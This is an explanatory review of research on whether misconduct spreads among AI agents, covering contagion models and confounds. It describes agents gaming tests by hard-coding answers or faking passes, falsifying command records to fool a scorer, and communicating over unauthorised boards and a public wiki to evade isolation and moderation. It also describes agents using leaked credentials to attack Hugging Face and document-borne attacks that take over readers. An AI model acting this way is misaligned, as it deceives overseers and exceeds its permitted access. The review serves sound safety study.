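The simulations also measured contact and adoption separately. In a larger set of smaller communities, only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean agents read carried the attack, depending on the model. When a clean agent read a document carrying the attack, it adopted the attacker's goal 69% to 100% of the time. Spread was therefore limited more by what agents read than by their resistance. As in the AgentWorm trials, agents that adopted the goal didn't recover. It stayed in their memories with no measurable decay over 15 steps.

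About ten steps typically passed between an agent's infection and the infections it caused. The researchers warn that this interval mainly reflects how often the simulation's schedule gave agents a turn, and they warn against comparing it with the timing of a biological disease. The interval also doesn't show how quickly, in hours or days, an outbreak would spread through a real company.

For this kind of spread, the duration used in a useful R0 also has to include how long a document stays in circulation. In one run, an agent wrote a document at step 5 that directly infected 14 agents over the next 41 steps. Those agents and the ones they went on to infect made up 22 of the run's 30 cases. Resetting the author's memory at step 6 would have left the document in circulation, like the payroll agents' notes file.

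### When one exposure isn't enough

All these calculations assume that a single exposure can cause adoption and that each further exposure is another independent chance. If one message has a 10% chance of causing adoption, three messages have a 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% chance. Sociologists call this simple contagion. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), by Damon Centola and Michael Macy, describes complex contagion, in which people adopt a behaviour only after several others have. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) connects complex contagion with behaviours that are risky, costly and new. It describes the usual model as one in which a person adopts a behaviour once a threshold is reached, set as either a number of adopters or a fraction of the person's contacts.

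R0 can be badly wrong about whether a behaviour will spread by complex contagion. Suppose every agent adopts a shortcut only after seeing three different agents use it. One affected agent among unaffected ones will convert nobody, however many it contacts, so R0 is zero. But three affected agents that all work with the same colleagues can convert them all, and the shortcut may then spread through the whole system. A safety test that introduced one affected agent at a time would miss this risk.

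Links to distant parts of a network help a simple contagion spread, because one contact is enough to start a new cluster of cases. But an agent catches a complex contagion only if several of its contacts are affected. That is more likely in a clustered network, where an agent's contacts are also in contact with one another.

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how peer endorsements affect the chance that an agent adopts a claim, using two small language models. They told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, then asked it to adopt or decline the claim. The probability of adoption followed an S-shaped curve, low at first and then rising steeply. A plausible claim needed about three endorsements from experts to reach a 50% chance of adoption,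 and about nine from unreliable peers. When they connected 30 such agents in networks, the claim reached 67% of them on average in a clustered network and 43% in a random one with the same number of links.

Whether the contagion was simple or complex depended partly on the agents' instructions. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that agents told to be credulous adopted the claim after a single endorsement, while those told to be very sceptical never adopted it. The experiment concerned a harmless belief, and each agent saw a count of its peers' opinions instead of their arguments. It may therefore be weak evidence about misconduct, which requires an agent to act, not just agree.

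Recovery also differed from that in a simple contagion, where bringing R0 below 1 eventually ends an outbreak. The researchers added permanent believers until the whole population held the claim, then removed that pressure, and the population kept believing. Conditions too weak to start the belief were strong enough to maintain it, and this effect was largest for the least plausible claims.

An R0 can be calculated even when its assumptions fail. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated evacuation in which alarm spread from one agent. The researchers fitted two standard epidemic models, SIS and one with lasting immunity, and divided the transmission rate by the recovery rate to obtain R0. Neither model matched both phases of the observed curve with a single pair of rates, so the R0 is a doubtful summary of how the alarm spread.

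The document attacks look more like simple contagion. In the large communities, 286 agents that weren't chosen as starting points became infected, and 90% of them were infected by the first document they read that was judged to be infected. R0 is a reasonable measure for these attacks, but this has to be checked for each behaviour.

### What nobody has measured in deployed systems

The largest body of field data comes from Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents over a month and found that hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents barely adapted to the agents they interacted with. Both findings can be true if a hostile thread affects an agent's replies only while the thread is in its context. Agents would then be exposed to hostility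 and adopt it briefly, with little chance of an epidemic beyond the thread.

Moltbook is also a poor place to look for transmission. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) cites a finding by the security firm Wiz that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Agents with the same owner may behave alike because the owner gave them the same instructions. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), which estimates how moods pass between agents on the site, recommends controlled simulations and manual checks as the next step.

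The rate of first deviations in ordinary work is unknown. The Tencent researchers' baseline had 20 normal tasks per model, and even if a model committed no violations in those tasks, its true rate could be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 decisions without a violation.

Contact rates are also unknown. The same team showed that two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data under a common default setting, and that switching off the receiver's network stopped the exchange. But the researchers supplied the address and no AI agent took part, so the test didn't measure how often agents would use this route. The team's adoption figures come from planted, half-finished misconduct, which may be more or less persuasive than what agents send one another. The cleanup rates in AgentWorm's projection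 are guesses about how attentive operators are.

The missing numbers aren't available even for the best-documented incident. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board in July 2026 and that about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Those figures give the size of the outbreak, if it was one, but calculating an R0 would require knowing which agents joined because of something they read on the board and which agents they then influenced. The Tencent researchers propose experiments that record which session read which text and what it did or sent next, and that measure how often deviations start and how long they last.

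## When many copies of one model fail together, has anything spread?

When many copies of one model go wrong together, the main alternative explanation to contagion is a common cause, such as their shared weights, instructions or task.

Suppose 1,000 agents each repair a different program, and none of them reads anything that another wrote. Of these, 300 delete a failing test instead of fixing the fault it detects. The cause might be a shared instruction to keep working until no test fails. Under that instruction, every agent gets stuck at some point and then has a 30% chance of deleting the test.

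Suppose instead that the instruction is harmless, but one agent deletes a test and tells two others about the trick. An hour later both use it, and each tells two more. New cases keep doubling every hour, so the total is 255 after seven hours. The run ends during the eighth hour with 300 cases. The final count is the same as in the first example, but other observations differ.

| Observation | Shared instruction | One seed that spreads |
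|---|---|---|
| Timing | Deletions start when agents get stuck, whatever the others have done | One case, then 2, 4, 8 and so on |
| Contact | Agents that receive no messages delete tests as often as the rest | After the first case, only agents that were told of the trick delete tests |
| Messages blocked after four hours | About 300 agents still delete tests | The total stops at 31 |
| Instruction rewritten before the start | Few or no deletions | No change |

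Timing is the weakest evidence of whether a failure has spread between agents. If the operators start the agents in batches that double in size every hour, a shared instruction produces cases that double every hour, just as contagion could. Transmission can also produce a sudden jump, if one agent posts the trick where all the others read it at once. The pattern of contact between agents is more useful, but it can mislead when similar agents seek each other out. Blocking messages is the best test if nothing else changes, and experiments that expose agents at random work for the same reason.

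The two causes can also combine. If 200 agents delete tests when messages are blocked and 300 do when messages get through, contact accounts for the extra 100 cases and the instruction for most of the other 200.

### Friends, acne and height

Social scientists had this problem long before AI agents existed. Friends tend to be alike, partly because they influence each other and partly because people choose friends who resemble them (homophily). *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2011) shows that researchers generally can't separate the two from records of who knows whom and who does what. In its example, your friend jumps off a bridge and so do you. You might have jumped because your friend inspired you, because you became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge was collapsing.

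A single hidden trait can make behaviour look contagious. Suppose that thrill-seeking makes people jump off bridges and also makes them befriend other thrill-seekers. If Ann and Bob are friends, they are more likely to share the trait, so Ann's jump yesterday helps predict Bob's jump today, even if Bob never heard about it. Knowing that Ann jumped first therefore doesn't show that she influenced Bob. Researchers could rule out this explanation by adjusting for thrill-seeking, but only if somebody had measured it.

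Some researchers had hoped to solve this problem by looking at one-sided friendships. If Bob names Ann as a friend but Ann doesn't name Bob, Ann should influence Bob more than he influences her. Shalizi and Thomas show that homophily can produce this asymmetry too.

For AI agents, the hidden trait might be an impossible task. Suppose 300 of 1,000 agents have tasks they can't complete, all 300 cheat, and the rest don't. If agents only exchange messages with others on the same task, cheating agents will only have contact with other cheating agents. This looks like a perfect case of contagion, even if the messages had nothing to do with cheating. Hidden traits are easier to check for in agents than in friends, because researchers can usually find out which task each agent had and can run the same agents again without messages.

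*Detecting Implausible Social Network Effects in Acne, Height, and Headaches* (Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, 2008) applied a standard method for detecting contagion to things that friends can't plausibly catch from each other. In data on several thousand American adolescents, having a friend with acne was associated with 62% higher odds of acne, and having a friend with headaches with 47% higher odds of headaches. Each extra centimetre of a friend's height predicted about two extra millimetres of the adolescent's own. The effects shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for the friends' shared surroundings. Other researchers had used similar methods to argue that obesity spreads between friends. The acne result makes a positive finding from such methods weak evidence of contagion, though it doesn't refute the obesity claim.

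### Monoculture and shared mistakes

In farming, a monoculture is a crop of a single variety, which one pest can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies the term to many firms that rely on the same algorithm. A job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually try another, but that doesn't help if every employer ranks applicants with the same program, because they all make the same mistake without anything passing between them. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that firms sharing a program can make worse hires overall, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaced.

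Running many agents on the same model also makes real contagion easier, since a message that changes one copy's behaviour will probably change the others' too. So if all the affected agents ran on one model, the failure could have spread between them or arisen in each one separately.

Using several models should help if they make different mistakes. Two models that each get 10% of questions wrong will both be wrong on 1% of questions if their errors are independent, but on 10% if they get the same questions wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time.

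Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would cause good models to be marked wrong for the same correct answers. The study measured answers to test questions rather than misconduct, but it suggests that similar failures in two companies' agents are poor evidence of contact between the agents.

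The contagion tensor, a framework from June 2026, tries to measure coupling against this background of similarity. It records how far the outputs of language models vary together across agents, time steps and kinds of input, such as text and images. The results go into a ratio called the coupling amplification factor (CAF):

CAF = average coupling in the condition being tested / average coupling in a baseline condition

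A CAF of 1 means the condition adds nothing to the baseline, even if the outputs are very similar. When agents with the same persona communicated only by text, the CAF was about 1.0 for both models tested, so the messages didn't amplify the coupling.

In a simulation, images appeared to amplify contagion, with a CAF of 1.40. The CAF fell to 0.87 when the developers switched off the part of their simulator that perturbed outputs if images were present. The simulated result is therefore not evidence that images make agents' behaviour more contagious, because the simulator's design produced the effect. A later test with real images on GPT-4o-mini gave a CAF of 1.72, which the developers treat as validating the simulation. But agreement with an effect they had built in can't validate much, so the 1.72 should be treated as a separate result from one model.

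### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but many found a way to communicate, and some went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

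The main board began late on 8 July. An agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in a store of software packages that other agents also used, so it wrote a request for help as a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

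Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already discovered how to generate the secret codes they were supposed to capture. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any code obtained improperly. OpenAI used no such check, so submitting the codes would have worked.

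The investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. Agents could have several motives, and the investigators didn't check the labels in detail. OpenAI's own report emphasizes the solutions, describing the attack as an attempt to find or steal them.

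### What the agents already had in common

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. Those 198 were 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. A shared cause, being stuck, brought agents to the board before they had read any messages there.

OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part. These agents have more time both to read messages and to run out of legitimate ideas, so even if agents that read more messages also cheated more, the messages might not be the cause.

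OpenAI's agents also shared a habit of communicating without permission. They had been improvising message boards during training since May. According to the company, training reinforced this behaviour, which probably began when agents extended what they had learned from using an official collaboration tool.

OpenAI moved the agents to a fresh package store on 6 July, which it says erased all the messages on the earlier board. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the following afternoon some agents were communicating again. This is close to a test of what happens when contact is cut off. The behaviour returned without the old messages, which suggests that it came from the model's weights, combined with tasks that again left many agents stuck.

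The July agents also invented message boards more than once. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents were already exchanging messages by another method about five hours before the main board began, and that the main board's founder didn't know about them. The founder later reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, although its own message had inspired them. An agent's account of where an idea came from therefore can't replace a record of what the agent had read.

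In late May, agents doing unrelated work had already found exposed Hugging Face credentials online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

### What passed between them

The attack itself is much harder to explain without contact between agents. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to get data from the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds abandoned other projects to join in. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

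Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined it. Their weights and tasks hadn't changed that morning, but the messages they could read had. The agents were looking for a way to cheat because their tasks were impossible, but it was the board that led so many of them to suddenly choose the same one. One agent gave both reasons after noting that the attack was outside the intended scope: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

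The agents also tried to fool the scorer by falsifying the record of their own commands. At least three seem to have worked out how to do this independently, but their methods didn't spread. One of their transcripts ended about 22 seconds after the agent succeeded, probably because it had crashed its own run. Another agent then posted a working method with reusable code. At least 30 agents had falsified a record by the end of 9 July, and the investigators eventually found 96, or about 7% of the transcripts. A few of these agents found a method independently, and most of the rest probably copied or built on shared code.

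Mailboxes, folders where an agent could receive messages, have a similar history. The first clear example appeared on the evening of 9 July, and nobody posted in it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The earliest clear case of copying came later on 10 July, when an agent inspected another agent's mailbox, called it a "new convention" in its reasoning and made its own.

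The number of participants over time is a poor guide to whether anything spread. Some of the growth came from new agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Activity fell sharply on 12 July because a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably when an outside process ended their runs. Anyone fitting a standard epidemic curve to these numbers could mistake the launches for transmission and the shutdown for recovery.

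The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved and made errors that they caught only later. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, so the record of who posted what is fairly good, but the reasons an agent acted after reading a message are less certain.

Running the same evaluation with and without a message board would show how much the board added, but the investigators couldn't query the research model, which OpenAI has since deactivated. After the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. These shared conditions clearly mattered a lot, but the test doesn't show how many of the 700 agents would have attacked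 Hugging Face without the board.

### How did they find the same place?

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* leaves open how the agents converged on shared boards. They might have learned the location through an unrecognised channel, from a clue in their tasks or from the public web, or they might have discovered it independently.

The transcripts suggest that agents discovered the July board independently. Agents with impossible tasks tried to use the package store to cheat, and there they saw folders that other agents had created. They had few other places to look. But once the first request for help was visible, later agents found a message there too, so only the earliest discoveries were fully independent.

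It is less clear how agents found DSEwiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone could edit. The technology site tbreak reports that OpenAI agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May 2026 and succeeded on 24 May. In June they began to address one another and share answers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks, while Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits over about two months. The agents chose their own names, so 3,700 isn't necessarily the number of agents.

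The messages contained test answers and ways around restrictions. The programmer Simon Willison suggests that the agents shared answers because their tasks had a time limit. A wiki's edit history shows what agents wrote, but not which agents read an answer or whether they used it instead of working it out themselves. Replies are better evidence, because they show that a message reached another agent.

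On 19 June, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting wiki pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names that started with "ZZZ", which would delay their deletion. Messages on the July board started with "zz" because the tool that agents used to read the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top. Since each group had its own reason for the trick, agents with the same training could easily have found it twice, without one group handing it down to the next.

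Activity on the wiki stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, but returned briefly on 1 and 2 July. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more sites where agents gathered. Agents may have told one another about these sites, or many copies of a model may have looked for somewhere to write and made similar choices. The agents' transcripts could settle this by showing whether an agent first found a site's address in a message or through its own search.

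## Do AI agents pick up misconduct from one another?

In controlled experiments, some AI agents copy misconduct they see in other agents' work, and they misbehave far more often than agents working alone. The largest set of such experiments appears in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a November 2026 preprint by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School. Reward hacking means passing a test by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked, and recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before starting it. Other researchers haven't yet reviewed the paper, and Vaid owns part of a start-up that builds simulations of companies out of AI agents.

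### A test that no honest program can pass

Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests before submitting it. One of the tests required a wrong answer. For example, if the task was to add two numbers, a test might require 2 + 3 to equal 6. A correct program would fail that test, but an agent could cheat by adding a line that returns 6 when the inputs are 2 and 3. The instructions forbade such cheating and told agents that couldn't complete the task to write "ABORT" and explain why.

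When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of each member's code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated even though the record was empty. Vaid traced this early cheating to a common cause, a sentence in the teams' instructions saying that a program would count as accepted if it passed the tests the agents could run. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

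In later rounds, 94% of agents with an accepted cheat in their record cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of exposure, because some problems may tempt every member of a team to cheat. Vaid avoided this by planting records, with 78 agents in each condition.

| Accepted cheats in the planted record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
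|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Seeing one cheat produces most of the effect, and seeing two more adds little, which is close to simple contagion. Vaid pooled ten comparisons and estimates that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119, or by 63 under a different statistical method.

Exposure to an accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases that showed it an accepted cheat.

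### Permission or method?

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The accepted label may act as permission, because it shows what the team tolerates. The code also shows an agent how to pass a test that every correct program fails. Four results for GPT-5.6 Luna, from three of the experiments, help separate these explanations.

| | Nothing about acceptance | Told that passing code is accepted |
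|---|---|---|
| No cheat in view | 4 of 68 cheated (6%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Cheat in view | 54 of 84 (64%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

In the bottom right cell, the cheat also had an "accepted" label. The experiments differed in other ways, so the gaps are approximate, but permission and method each seem to increase cheating on their own.

The best evidence that permission matters is that copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid left the code unchanged but added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents also mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, and one wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". This is weaker evidence, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour.

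Rejecting a cheat does little to protect other agents because it doesn't quarantine the code, so they can still read it and learn the method. Most agents copied a planted cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

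Most of this copying would have happened without a peer. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's.

Neither explanation easily accounts for why agents copied the cheat less often when a note acknowledged that the test was faulty. The code and its acceptance were unchanged, but the copying rate fell from 86% to 44% among GPT-4.1 agents and from 61% to 32% among GPT-5.6 Terra agents. Some agents may have taken the accepted code as evidence that the test's odd answer was correct, which would make them mistaken rather than dishonest. The note may also have reminded them of the rule.

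Vaid also trained a detector on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to look for signs that it treated cheating as permitted. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so the label may not have caused the difference. Agents may treat seeing a cheat as partial permission, in which case the two explanations aren't fully separate.

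*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how agents respond to news about peers when the news contains no method to copy. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. Their instructions mentioned an environmental regulation, and suppliers certified under it charged nearly twice as much as the others. When enforcement was weak, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time, and 92% of the time after being told that a peer had been fined. Gemini 3 Flash went from 12% to 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit had less effect and reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount in only two of the twelve models.

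In this experiment, good conduct spread more readily than bad. A deadline reduced compliance more than any news about peers did. Under the same weak enforcement, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less when a user said the purchase was urgent. A shared deadline could therefore be a common cause of widespread rule-breaking.

### Where the cheating stopped

Changing a cheat's label from "accepted" to "rejected" made agents less likely to copy it, whereas a flu virus doesn't become less infectious when a doctor identifies it. Some of Vaid's other results also fit the infection metaphor poorly.

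In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of these, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the previous agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had not. The effect therefore depended mostly on the text of the original conversation.

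Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread from a single agent. Each network contained one planted agent that cheated in every round and 64 planted agents that submitted honest code. The other 191 were live agents, and each saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. On one programming problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

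The planted cheater can't explain all of this. It had six neighbours, about 3% of the live agents, so most of the 11% that cheated in the first of those rounds hadn't seen its code. They may have been reacting to seeing honest agents fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

All 3,055 agents in the networks that worked on another problem followed the rule, even though the model, the kind of network and the kind of planted cheater were the same as in the networks where cheating spread. A reproduction number measured on one task may therefore be a poor predictor of spread on another. If the 44% and 2% pool both problems, they also overstate the influence of neighbours, since nearly all the agents with cheating neighbours were working on the problem where cheating spread.

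Warnings worked well under some conditions. When a cheat had no label, one chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

The same warning worked less well when the cheat was marked as accepted in the shared record: 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. This fits the permission explanation, because the label contradicts the warning about what the team allows. The warning's placement also mattered, since a note that an honest agent left in the shared record, above its own code, had almost no effect.

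### Copying the copies

Misconduct spreads in a chain only if agents copy it from other agents that copied it themselves. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, looked for such chains. The researchers began with two small models that had learned to cheat in training. They then had fourteen other models write programs, giving them three, five or ten of one small model's submissions for other tasks as references. They counted a program as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed a flawed test and failed a stricter one.

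With ten references, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its programs, compared with 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The trick was a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passes. A cruder trick, which stops the tests early and reports success, spread less, and Claude Opus 4.7 copied it 19% of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because the file looks like a reusable part of the test setup, while a bare command to stop looks out of place.

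Testing only a model's first attempt can also miss its susceptibility. After seeing the configuration trick, GPT-5.5 cheated in up to 25% of the cases where its first program failed and the researchers let it revise using the test results.

To build chains, Hu and colleagues gave each new agent the previous agent's passing programs as references. The original cheater took part only at the start. They calculate whether cheats gain or lose ground with a propagation factor:

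R = kθ₁/u₀

Here k is the number of references, θ₁ is the chance that an agent cheats when exactly one reference is a cheat, and u₀ is the chance that it passes honestly when none is. The formula follows from a short argument:

1. Suppose that a small share x of the circulating programs are cheats. An agent with k references then sees one with a probability of about kx.
2. It therefore produces a cheat about kxθ₁ of the time, and an honest program that passes about u₀ of the time.
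3. Only passing programs move on, so the next share of cheats is about kxθ₁/u₀, which is R times x.

If k is 5, θ₁ is 0.1 and u₀ is 0.8, R is 0.625 and the cheats die out. On harder tasks, where u₀ is 0.4, R is 1.25 and the cheats spread. The agents are no more willing to cheat on these tasks, but they produce fewer honest programs, so the cheats are less diluted. The formula assumes that agents never cheat without seeing a cheat, but Vaid's agents sometimes did.

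The chains behaved much as the formula predicts. Across all tasks, honest programs generally diluted the cheats. But on hard tasks, cheats persisted in several chains after the original cheater had gone, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the cruder trick became more common from step to step.

Code comments justifying the trick also became more frequent and more persuasive along the way. The researchers then used a Gemini agent from the sixth step as a new source. When Llama 3.3 70B revised its failed programs with ten references, it never copied the trick from the original source but copied it 38% of the time from the sixth-step version. Among these studies, this result is the closest parallel to a pathogen evolving as it spreads.

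### Taking over a half-finished offence

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* reports a test of more serious misconduct, called RogueHandoff-20. Its 20 scenarios cover areas such as finance, medical communication and the shutdown of a model. In each, an agent has two tools for inspecting the case, a third that takes a forbidden action and a fourth that resolves the matter safely. The Tencent researchers had a model with weakened refusals start each job, and they stopped it just before it took the forbidden action. The model under test then received this history as if it were its own, followed by the word "Continue". A log that the tested model couldn't alter recorded what it did next.

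| Model | Forbidden action on a normal task | When asked directly | After the unfinished history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The middle column is the baseline for the last one. Qwen took the forbidden action after 95% of the histories, but it did so nearly as often when simply asked to, so the history added only 5 percentage points. For DeepSeek, the history added 45 points. The researchers ran each scenario once per condition, so a single scenario shifts a result by 5 points, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

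The pending action seems to matter more than the history leading up to it. When the researchers cut the history at a quarter, half or three-quarters of its length, DeepSeek took no forbidden actions, but it ran out of time or left the job unresolved in all 60 of those runs, so it wasn't resisting. GLM-5.3 Flash took the forbidden action in six partial histories, all of which still contained a complete action after the cut.

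This resembles a new employee finishing a form that a colleague has already filled in. In contagion terms, the test measures whether an agent adopts misconduct after forced exposure to it. Because the researchers supplied every history and no agent passed anything on, they state that they haven't demonstrated a cascade.

### Games that make agents less agreeable

Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, use "misalignment contagion" to mean a change in an agent's apparent character. At IBM Research, they had groups of three agents talk and play five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets none. The agents answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, including agreeableness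 and Machiavellianism, before and after play. The study covers four models and more than 3,500 games.

Some agents became less pleasant with no bad influence present. When all three players were instructed to be "a competitive game player", Llama 3.3 70B's agreeableness score fell by 17 points out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score for believing that the end justifies the means rose by 19 points. The game or the instruction, which all the players shared, caused these changes.

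The better measure of contagion is how much more an agent's behaviour worsens when a malicious player joins. Chang and colleagues replaced the other two players with one told to value cooperation and one told to win by any means, including lying. Llama's scores on four antisocial traits then rose by an average of 25 points more than they had among identical players. The extra rise was about 9 points for DeepSeek and less than 2 for Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B.

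Chang and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, repeating the agent's original instructions (the system prompt) before every turn, and found that it often made matters worse. Llama's Machiavellianism rose by 45 points with the reminders, compared with 36 without them. Qwen's rose by 7 points with the reminders but fell by 8 without them. The researchers argue that a system prompt leaves out many of a model's usual tendencies, so repeating it doesn't reinforce them. A simpler explanation may be that the instructions told the agent to be competitive.

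Adding statements that matched the agent's earlier answers, such as one about treating people with kindness, worked better. With these statements, Llama's Machiavellianism score rose by only 4 points. But the statements came from the same collection as the questionnaires, so the agents may partly have been repeating answers they had just read. The scores also reflect how agents describe themselves, which may differ from how they act.

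### Following the majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues studied opinions instead of misconduct in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026). They simulated populations of 50 agents that all ran on the same model and chose between two positions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of the others' current opinions and picked a position to support. Agents had no memory, even of their own previous choices. They repeated the simulation with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs.

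An agent's choice depended on two forces, and one equation described almost every model and topic:

P = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P is the chance that an agent chooses the first opinion. The balance of opinion in the population, m, runs from −1, when all agents hold the second opinion, to 1, when all hold the first. The model's own bias is h, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so P moves from near 0 to near 1 as support for the first opinion grows.

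A population can get stuck on the opinion its members would not favour on their own if β is above 1 and their bias, h, is small enough. When β is 2, h must be below about 0.27. An agent with a bias of 0.27 is undecided when roughly 63% of the population holds the opposing view, and leans towards that view when the majority is larger.

Agents running Gemma 3 27B, for example, favoured gender self-identification over biological sex classification when the population started evenly split. When 45 of the 50 agents started out favouring biological sex classification, the population kept that view in nearly every run. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, agents running the same model always returned to renewables. A large starting majority could keep Gemma agents on the opinion they otherwise favoured less in more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 Mini, the ChatGPT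 model in the study.

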